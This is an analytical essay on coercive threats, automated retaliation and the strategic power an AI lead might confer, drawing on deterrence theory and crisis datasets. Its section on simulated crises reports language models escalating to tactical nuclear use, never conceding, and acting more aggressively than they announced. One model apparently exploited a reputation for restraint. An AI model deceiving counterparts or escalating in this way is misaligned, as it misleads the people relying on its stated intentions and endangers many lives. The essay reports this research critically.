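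Suppose that a state would lose 10 by complying with a demand and 1,000 in a disaster. If it refuses and the risk of disaster is *p*, its expected loss is 1,000*p*, so it will accept a risk of up to 10/1,000, or 1%. It refuses at a risk of 0.5%, where the expected loss is 5, and complies at 2%, where the expected loss is 20. A rival that would also lose 1,000 in a disaster but would lose 30 by complying will accept up to 3%. If both know these figures, the rival can raise the risk to 2% and expect the first state to give way. If each thinks that it would lose more by complying than the other would, both may keep raising the risk.

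Threatening a smaller risk of disaster is often better, because a threat of any size can fail. The target may misread the message or be unable to control its own forces. Suppose a government would gain 10 from success and lose 1,000 in a disaster, and its threat has a 10% chance of failing in this way. If the government is committed to certain disaster after a failure, its expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. If failure brings only a 2% risk of disaster, the expected result is 9 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 7. A 2% risk would still be enough to move a target that will accept at most a 1% risk.

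Often, though, the danger starts before the target has had time to respond. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and tells him to throw the gun out of the window. Until the hitchhiker decides, the driver runs the same risk as he does. If a crisis carried even a 0.5% chance of disaster while the target was deciding, the expected loss to the government in the example would offset 5 of the 10 it hoped to gain.

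Nobody can measure such risks to a fraction of a percentage point, and getting through one crisis does not show that the risk was small, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette does. Schelling says that a government cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that events will stay under control, such as bringing new weapons into a limited war. A cyberattack on a rival's AI laboratory might have that effect even if the attacker did not intend it.

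### Assurance

Every coercive threat implies an assurance, which is a promise not to carry out the threat if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if they expect that stopping will keep them from being shot.

Let *H* be the harm that the coercing government threatens and *D* the cost of doing what it demands. Let *q* be the chance that the target suffers the harm if it refuses, and *r* the chance that it suffers the harm even if it complies. Refusing has an expected cost of *qH*. Complying costs *D* + *rH*. The target should therefore comply when

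(*q* − *r*)*H* > *D*.

Suppose punishment would do the target harm *H* = 100 and the concession would do it harm *D* = 30. The target expects punishment with probability *q* = 0.5 if it refuses and *r* if it complies. The threat to punish refusal is equally credible whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.3. If *r* is 0.1, complying reduces the expected harm from punishment by 40, which is more than the 30 the target loses by conceding, so it complies. If *r* is 0.3, complying reduces that harm by only 20, so it refuses.

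To win compliance when *r* is 0.3, the government must either raise *q* above 0.6 or bring *r* below 0.2. Lowering *r* by 0.1 has the same effect as raising *q* by 0.1, so a step that raises both by the same amount gains nothing. Massing troops on a border, for example, makes an attack after refusal more likely, but it may also convince the target that the attack will come even if it complies. In the extreme form of this danger that Schelling described, an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has a reason to strike first.

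Assurance tends to be easier with deterrence, because the promise becomes more believable each day that the target stays behind the line and nobody shoots. With a compellent demand, the target has to give something up first and trust that no second demand will follow. Some people have said that the Bush administration meant to carry out the threat in its 2003 ultimatum to Iraq whatever Iraq did. If Iraqi leaders believed this, *q* and *r* were almost equal, and they had little reason to comply because they expected an invasion either way.

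Measures that make a threatened punishment more credible can also make a promise to lift it less credible. If Congress wrote a chip ban into law, Chinese officials would have less hope that they could wait for a president to tire of it, but they would also doubt that a president could lift it after they had made a concession. A state with a growing lead in AI faces a similar problem because its rivals may doubt its promises, so it needs ways to show restraint.

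### Evidence from past threats

Researchers mostly study threats that governments stated openly. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change the material status quo and threatened military force if it did not. The dataset leaves out threats made during wars and demands that the target accept the loss of something the challenger had already seized. A threat counts as a failure if the target refused and the challenger then took what it wanted by force.

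The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4%. The success rate varied greatly with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
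| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Democratic challenger | 65 | 40.0% |
| Other challenger | 145 | 42.1% |

The results for shows of force fit the theory of costly signals. But these are simple comparisons, and governments may mobilise mainly in the disputes they care about most. The figures therefore don't show whether mobilising troops revealed a government's existing resolve or added to it.

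The poor record of stronger challengers is more surprising. One explanation is that weak states seldom make threats unless they expect to succeed, while strong ones can risk failure. Sechser has suggested another explanation, that a powerful challenger gives its target more reason to stand firm to protect its reputation. This fits the logic of assurance, since the state best able to carry out one threat is also well placed to make another.

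Studies conflict on whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. *Standoffs*, a book chapter that analyses more than 200 compellent threats, finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others, even when they have nuclear superiority. It argues that carrying out a nuclear threat to coerce another state would do the threatening state too much harm for the threat to be credible. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count about 30% of their nuclear cases as successes and expect a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage to help in some crises. Neither result suggests that overwhelming destructive power reliably wins concessions.

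### Does backing down damage credibility?

The political scientist Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In his account, Nazi and American leaders predicted an opponent's behaviour from its power and what it had at stake in the crisis. He found no evidence that they relied on its record of backing down. Governments often fight over minor interests because they fear that retreat would encourage other challengers, and Press disputes the basis for this fear.

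Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that Press looked for evidence in the wrong place, because past behaviour shapes leaders' beliefs about an opponent's interests before a crisis begins. During a crisis, officials talk mostly about new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. A study of only the weeks after the invasion would have found no direct evidence of that reasoning.

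To test this, they used records of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001 and measured how often one state started a dispute with another in a given year. They gave a state a bad reputation score if it had yielded without using force, and the score faded to zero over ten years. The analysis controlled for power, distance, alliances, democracy and the number of disputes the state had recently been in. A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. When they excluded challenges from the state it had yielded to, the increase was about 60%, so onlookers seem to have drawn conclusions from its yielding too.

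The effect of backing down was strongest when the issue stayed the same. States that had backed down over territory were more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year, while backing down over other matters had no statistically significant effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader did not eliminate the effect.

The study does not quite refute Press, because it measures how often states are challenged, not whether opponents believe their threats during a crisis. States that yield may also have weaknesses that the study's statistical controls miss. A critic in War on the Rocks accepts that a country's record probably has some influence, but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The large territorial effect supports this view. By analogy, if the US government dropped its chip controls under pressure, its next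 threat over chips would probably lose more credibility than its promises about Taiwan.

### Testing audience costs

In Sechser's data, threats by democracies succeeded slightly less often than those of other governments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If making threats in public commits leaders to carrying them out, democracies should have done better, because voters and opposition parties can punish their leaders for retreating. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, a study by Downes and Sechser, explains that earlier research seemed to find a democratic advantage because its datasets contained few threats, let alone successful democratic ones, and did not properly measure whether a threat had worked.

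This is an indirect test. Autocrats may have audiences too, such as generals or party colleagues. Both kinds of leader could then tie their hands, and the comparison would show no difference. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis, used more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every compellent threat and compellent military mobilisation by American presidents since 1970. Its results cast doubt on theories of hand-tying, sunk-cost signals, reputation and assurance.

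## Handing threats over to machines

Leaders can find an excuse to back down even from a public threat. Automating the retaliation so that it needs no one's approval removes that option, which makes it look like the perfect commitment device. In the mineral dispute, the supplier's threat failed because the supplier preferred backing down to stopping shipments. If a computer stopped the shipments and nobody could restart them, that preference would no longer matter, and the customer would have to choose between losing 10 and losing 50.

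### The doomsday machine and the dead hand

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. His machine did well on most of these criteria, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill far too many people.

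The nearest real equivalent is a Soviet system called Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, but most disclosures by former insiders suggest that it was only partly automatic. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. If it then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and found that the high command could no longer communicate, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it. Some former officials have described a more automatic system, and the Russian government has never published the design.

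Perimeter was a poor commitment device because the Soviet government kept it secret, and the outside world learned the details only in the 1990s. Its main purpose seems to have been to give leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, since they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Perimeter ensured that the Soviet Union could retaliate, whereas Kahn's machine would have removed any doubt that a country would choose to.

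### The argument for automated threats

The case for automating a threat rests on five premises:

1. The threat would otherwise fail because the target expects the people behind it to back down.
2. A machine that nobody can stop removes their chance to back down.
3. The target knows about the machine and believes that it works.
4. The machine acts if the target does the forbidden thing, and only then.
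5. The target is still free to comply.

If all five are true, the target complies and the machine never has to act.

But targets often refuse even when they believe a threat. In the condition for compliance given earlier, (*q* − *r*)*H* > *D*, handing the threat to a machine raises *q*, the chance of harm after a refusal, but does not reduce *D*, the cost of complying. It lowers *r*, the chance of harm after compliance, only if the machine is more reliable than the people it replaces.

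A government would also be tempted to keep a secret off switch, which would let it look committed and still avoid a catastrophe. Rival officials would know this and doubt any claim that no switch existed. An inspection might convince them, but inspectors who learned where the machine's sensors were could also work out how to blind the sensors or feed them false data. Rendall and colleagues point out that adversaries can manipulate even frontier AI systems.

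People may still find automated threats believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. However, a survey about a hypothetical machine cannot show how officials would judge a real one they could not inspect.

Mistakes are harder to accept when nobody can reverse them. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. A machine built to retaliate on the same data would have launched. If such a machine had a 0.5% chance each year of acting by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake over 50 years would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. The machine makes war less likely only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than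 it causes accidental ones. If it cut the yearly risk of a deliberate attack from 0.6% to 0.2%, the total yearly risk would still rise from 0.6% to 0.7%.

AI might reduce such errors by interpreting the sensors better, but it could also make the threat harder to understand. "Five nuclear explosions" is a clear trigger, but it covers very little. Kahn discussed a version of his machine that would enforce a published list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. A longer and vaguer list would cover more, but the machine would have to interpret events, and the rival would have to guess how it would interpret them. Cyberattacks would be an especially bad trigger because it is often unclear who is responsible.

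If two such machines each have a 0.5% yearly chance of error and a strike by either would trigger the other, the chance of disaster over 50 years is about 39%. Machines that enforce demands can also leave both governments worse off when they work perfectly. Suppose two governments are each considering an irrevocable machine, to enforce opposite demands. A government gains 10 if it alone installs one and loses 10 if only its rival does. If both install one, each loses 50, and if neither does, nothing changes. Let *c* be the chance that the rival has already installed its machine. Installing one then yields 10(1 − *c*) − 50*c* on average, and holding back yields −10*c*. A government does better by installing whenever *c* is below 0.2, so if both governments think the chance is lower than that, both will install machines and lose 50. A government could prevent this by announcing its machine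 before the rival installs one, but the advantage of going first gives each government a reason to hurry.

### Promises that nobody can break

The same technology might make promises more believable. Rendall and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence could let countries bind themselves, which would help both cooperation and coercion. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and Jim Baker's chapter in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), edited by Hal Brands.

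Suppose one government promises to restore chip sales once another resumes mineral exports. The mineral exporter fears that the chip seller will accept the concession and then find a reason to delay. If both governments gave control of their export licences to an AI system they had both examined, the system could release the chips as the minerals crossed the border, and neither government would have to trust the other's later intentions. A state with a growing lead in AI might use a similar system to limit what it could do with that lead.

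For this to work, each government would have to verify that the system does what its designers promised, even in untested situations. Each would also have to verify that the copy in operation is the one the inspectors examined, that it receives accurate information about compliance, and that it controls the licences, with no way for its owner to override or replace it.

Checking that copies of an AI model match is easy, because a cryptographic fingerprint can show that two files are identical. Predicting the model's behaviour is much harder, because a large model consists of billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Ruling out an override may be hardest, because a sovereign state can change its laws or send soldiers into the data centre. A machine could probably do no more than make breaking the promise visible and damaging to the state. For a simple exchange of goods,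 a neutral inspector and staged deliveries might achieve nearly as much.

States also might not use the technology mainly for promises. The first government able to bind itself convincingly could issue an irrevocable demand before its rival had the same ability.

### Language models in simulated crises

Inspectors who cannot predict a model's behaviour from its weights would have to test it, and researchers have begun testing models in simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most language models escalated in wargames among invented countries. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

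In Payne's 2026 study, newer models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model intended, and the opponent was not told that it was an accident.

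| Share of games in which the model went at least this far | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated its less extreme choices. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions.

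Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18% of the time after the use of tactical weapons. The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time.

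GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. Without a deadline, it lost every game against another model because its opponents came to predict that it would hold back. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. In one of these, its actions had repeatedly fallen short of what it announced, and Gemini cited this pattern when it predicted a conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, though perhaps not intentionally. Either way, its long record of restraint poorly predicted what it would do when it was about to lose, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to verify a machine's promises by testing it.

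The study is weaker evidence about how AI would behave in a real crisis. In its game, the side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins. A model that conceded would usually have lost ground, so the scoring may explain the lack of concessions as much as the models' own tendencies do. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and full of "bravado", and Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictability as a tool partly repeat that description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style.

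Some of the conclusions rest on very few games. Payne argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict, citing two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible and played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other features. Payne acknowledges this limitation and says that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings statistically.

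Jensen and colleagues tested many more cases but gave the models no opponent. In each question of their benchmark, published in August 2026, a model advises a real country on a single decision. Eight American and Chinese models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

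These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because each of his games offered many chances to use a weapon. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in 26% of such games, still well below the 64% to 86% in Payne's study. The studies tested different models, but the presence of an opponent and rules that reward escalation probably explain much of the remaining gap.

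The models' answers on the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and left some randomness in the models' output, so a builder could make the answers more consistent. But an automated threat requires a rival to know what will happen if it crosses a line. If a language model makes the decision, the threat may be closer to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", whether or not the model's owner intended that.

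### Pledges to keep humans in control

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said that "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". But in the same sentence he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" it makes, which is a much broader category.

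The Chinese account was less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described Xi's call for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but did not mention military decisions. Neither government appears to have published an agreed text. Eight days after the announcement, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

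The 2026 understanding builds on earlier pledges about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some such commitment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep it, since automation might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground. The 2026 understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but so far the evidence for it is Bessent's description. Lonergan notes that the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September include no means of verification, so they do not help enforce the understanding.

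The pledge still discourages one kind of automated threat. A government that wanted to coerce its rival with an unstoppable machine would have to announce the machine, which would openly break the pledge. Keeping the machine secret would avoid an open breach but would not deter anyone. The pledge does much less to discourage a system like Perimeter, whose owner wants to be sure of retaliating and has no need to tell the enemy about it.

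Much also depends on what counts as human involvement. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would arguably have qualified, since leaders switched it on and officers made the final launch. A commander who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is also involved. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes armed forces as rapidly bringing AI into all aspects of their operations, potentially including nuclear command and control. AI could therefore influence which attacks a leader believes are under way, even if only the leader can order a response. If "major military actions" is the right reading, governments remain free to automate smaller cyberattacks and decisions to cut off chips or minerals.

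## How much coercive power a lead in AI would give

Some strategists expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to dictate terms to all the others. If they are right, that state would hardly need to cut off its own retreat or stake its reputation to make its threats credible, because it could take by force much of what its rivals refused to hand over.

### The case for a decisive advantage

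Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects the military advantage to come from much faster progress in all fields of science and technology. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War. *AGI as National Security*, another online summary, reports that he uses the war to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is worth, since one side dominated completely although the two were about equal in numbers.

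*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a small lead might grow into a large one. A developer might build an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, the copies would do a decade of AI development in a year. The developer could then look for what the paper calls superweapons. Some of these, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure, would give "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue adversaries whose nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would require overcoming the deterrents too, through a disarming first strike or a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

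Economic growth could add to the advantage. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A state whose economic growth accelerated anywhere near that much could withstand a trade cut-off that would ruin its rival and pay generously for concessions.

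A state can use a lead in AI to dictate terms only if several conditions hold. Its early lead has to grow faster than rivals can copy or steal the technology. It has to turn new knowledge into working weapons before rivals find countermeasures. Those weapons have to defeat nuclear retaliation, or give the state so much power below the nuclear level that retaliation hardly matters. Rival leaders have to believe the weapons work. They also have to expect better treatment if they comply, which is hard to expect when the state making the demands could do as it liked afterwards. Finally, the leading state has to keep control of its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably fail to do so if it let AI systems improve one another at full speed.

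A lead of a few months, like today's, would be decisive only on fairly extreme assumptions about how fast AI research becomes. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months. If research became ten times faster in both countries and the lag stayed the same, the American lead would be worth just under six years of progress at the old pace. Even at that speed, the United States would have to stay two years ahead to match the lower figure in the Gulf War comparison. The gap could widen if American research sped up first, and a larger acceleration would make each month of lead worth more.

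Hendrycks and colleagues advise against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They do not expect the Chinese government to wait passively for the result of a giant government project to build it, which satellites could easily spot.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon answered such claims in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed opponent.

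His argument begins with Schelling's point that a nuclear state can hurt an enemy without first beating its army. An invader with swarms of AI-guided drones might defeat a nuclear state's army and still lose several of its own cities to a nuclear strike.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today, North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it make the Kim government give up its weapons programme or behave better in other ways. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let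 a state overrun a small nuclear power.

Nuclear weapons may explain only part of North Korea's safety. The country can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, and nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. The case is better evidence that a huge advantage in weapons and wealth does not make a small state obey.

Fearon compares a conventional struggle between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A struggle between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war or accepting limited nuclear damage, and the side willing to bid more wins. A state can keep bidding after its army has lost, so how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional forces.

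Schelling's reasoning about acceptable risk suggests that a lead in AI could make a state willing to run a greater risk of war. The state in the earlier example would lose 10 by giving way and 1,000 in a nuclear war, so it will accept a risk of war of up to 1%. If AI gave it a missile defence that halved its losses in such a war to 500, it would accept a risk of up to 2%.

| What the leading state demands | Rival's loss from giving way | Risk the rival will accept | Who outbids whom before the new defence | After it |
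|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small trade concession | 5 | 0.5% | Leading state | Leading state |
| A disputed reef | 15 | 1.5% | Rival | Leading state |
| The fall of the rival's government | 300 | 30% | Rival | Rival |

The defence is good enough for the leading state to win the reef, but far from good enough for it to bring down the government. To do that, it would have to cut its own losses in a nuclear war by 97%, to about 33. A state with a lead in AI could therefore win concessions on lesser issues long before it could win them on vital ones.

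### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

Fearon argues that a state could escape the auction altogether only if it had a nearly perfect defence or could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike.

In a first strike, the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Suppose there are 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, each attack would need to succeed 99.95% of the time. The true odds would depend on how correlated the failures were, and Fearon doubts that anyone could estimate them. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but an attacker could not improve a first strike this way because it would happen only once.

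He also argues that some things are unpredictable for any intelligence. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. Physics might determine how the coin lands, but the AI would not have the necessary measurements. Whether China and the United States will be at war in 2028 is similarly hard to forecast, because too many small, invisible events affect the outcome. An AI could offer a probability instead, but a president who was told that a first strike had a 95% chance of success would have no earlier cases to check the forecast against, and so could not tell whether it was excellent or badly wrong.

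Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on. He argues that sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many sensors into one picture of where everything is, may be intractable for a whole nuclear arsenal, even for quantum computers. The difficulty is in matching the readings. If two sensors each detect ten trucks that look alike, there are about 3.6 million ways to match one sensor's trucks to the other's, and a third sensor raises the number to 13 trillion. Geist adds that the defender can make the problem arbitrarily harder with decoys.

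Even when there are many possible combinations, a tracking program does not have to check them all. It can discard the implausible ones and accept an approximate answer, which is good enough for many military purposes. But an approximate answer is much less useful to an attacker who could lose a city for each launcher the program missed.

A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems might avoid the problem by disabling many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. States can also isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks.

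A different weakness of missile defence is that nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. If AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, governments could move their missile submarines to large lakes in their own territory, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

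Each of these countermeasures takes time and money, and a state with few weapons has less room for error than Russia or the United States. But the attacker would face delays too, because even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Fearon does not expect AI to remove those obstacles.

### Where the reply is weaker

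Fearon limits his argument to vital interests and accepts that a lead in AI could matter a good deal elsewhere. Better targeting might help the Chinese armed forces disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks while shutting down its enemy's command systems might gain a large conventional military advantage, at least for a while, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects the country would then have bigger problems than nuclear strategy.

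The "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could be useful to a coercer for the same reason. Suppose the leading state could switch off a rival's power grid for a month, and threatened to do so unless the rival changed its trade rules. The rival's government would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over trade rules, so its warheads would do little to deter the demand. But if the leading state carried out the threat, a month without power could kill many people and might persuade the rival's leaders that their survival was at stake. Neither side could be sure in advance how much harm it would take to persuade them, so the two states would again be competing over which would accept the greater risk of nuclear war.

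Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of superweapons that nobody can foresee today. Fearon dismisses this kind of argument as "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If strategists may assume any capability that physics allows, he says, they can imagine endless threats with no defence, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere. Racing to acquire such capabilities first would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with them. This is a good reason not to base policy on imaginary weapons, but it does not make surprises less likely, and a state that wants to be safe from them has to rely on several different means of retaliation.

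Rendall and colleagues give a different reply, that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe supports this, and Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly plan a first strike, but he sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

A rival that wrongly thought it had lost its deterrent might give in to a bluff. But it might also conclude that it would be at the leading state's mercy whether or not it complied, which would give it little reason to comply and some reason to put its forces on a hair trigger, or even to attack before the lead grew. The leading state could also misjudge its own position. In the numerical example, if it wrongly believed that its missile defence would halve its losses, it would accept twice as much risk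 as it should, and could enter a contest over the reef that it would otherwise have avoided.

Such beliefs already influence policy advice. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese official could reasonably infer from this that influential Americans expected the winner to gain a great deal of power, and might prepare for that outcome whether or not Fearon was right.

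### What nuclear superiority has bought

Nobody has yet had a decisive lead in AI, but states with nuclear weapons have often faced rivals with far fewer or none. Political scientists disagree about whether this advantage helped them get their way. In 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two opposing studies in the same issue.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used Sechser's data on compellent threats and found, as *Standoffs* did, that nuclear states' threats succeeded no more often than other states'. This held even after they allowed for the chance that nuclear states choose different disputes. They point out that carrying out a nuclear threat has drawbacks for the state that made it, and that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing disputed territory.

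In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He divided them into pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its main goals in 14 of 26 cases (54%), compared with 4 of 26 (15%) for the side with fewer. Kroenig's explanation, which resembles Fearon's auction, is that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one.

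The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether explicit demands for change succeeded, and many of the targets in their data had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig asks which side won crises between nuclear powers, including crises in which one side only wanted to keep what it had. Superiority could help a state keep what it has without helping it extract concessions.

Kroenig's 52 observations are also weaker evidence than 52 independent cases would be, because one side's victory usually means the other's defeat and a single crisis can supply several pairs of states. The superior side was often the United States, which had other advantages, although Kroenig's statistical tests control for some of them.

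Even in his figures, the superior side failed to achieve its goals almost half the time. The nearest precedent for a strategic monopoly is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, though the American arsenal was still small. These cases suggest that if a lead in AI weakened nuclear retaliation without eliminating it, the side with the lead might win more crises but would still be far from able to dictate terms.

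### Why secret cyber capabilities make poor threats

A lead in AI might show up first in cyber operations, but a state that proves it has a secret way into a rival's systems may lose that access, because the proof helps the rival find and repair the flaw. Missiles mostly do not raise this problem, since they are still dangerous after being displayed at a parade.

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm to the target, and complying with the attacker's demand would do 30. Without proof, the target thinks there is only a 20% chance that the threat is real. It expects to lose 20 by refusing, so it refuses. Now suppose the attacker proves its ability by briefly breaking into the system. The target now believes the threat but has an 80% chance of repairing the flaw the attacker used before the attack comes. It still expects to lose 20 by refusing, so it refuses again. Proof helps the attacker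 only if the target's chance of a timely repair is below 70%.

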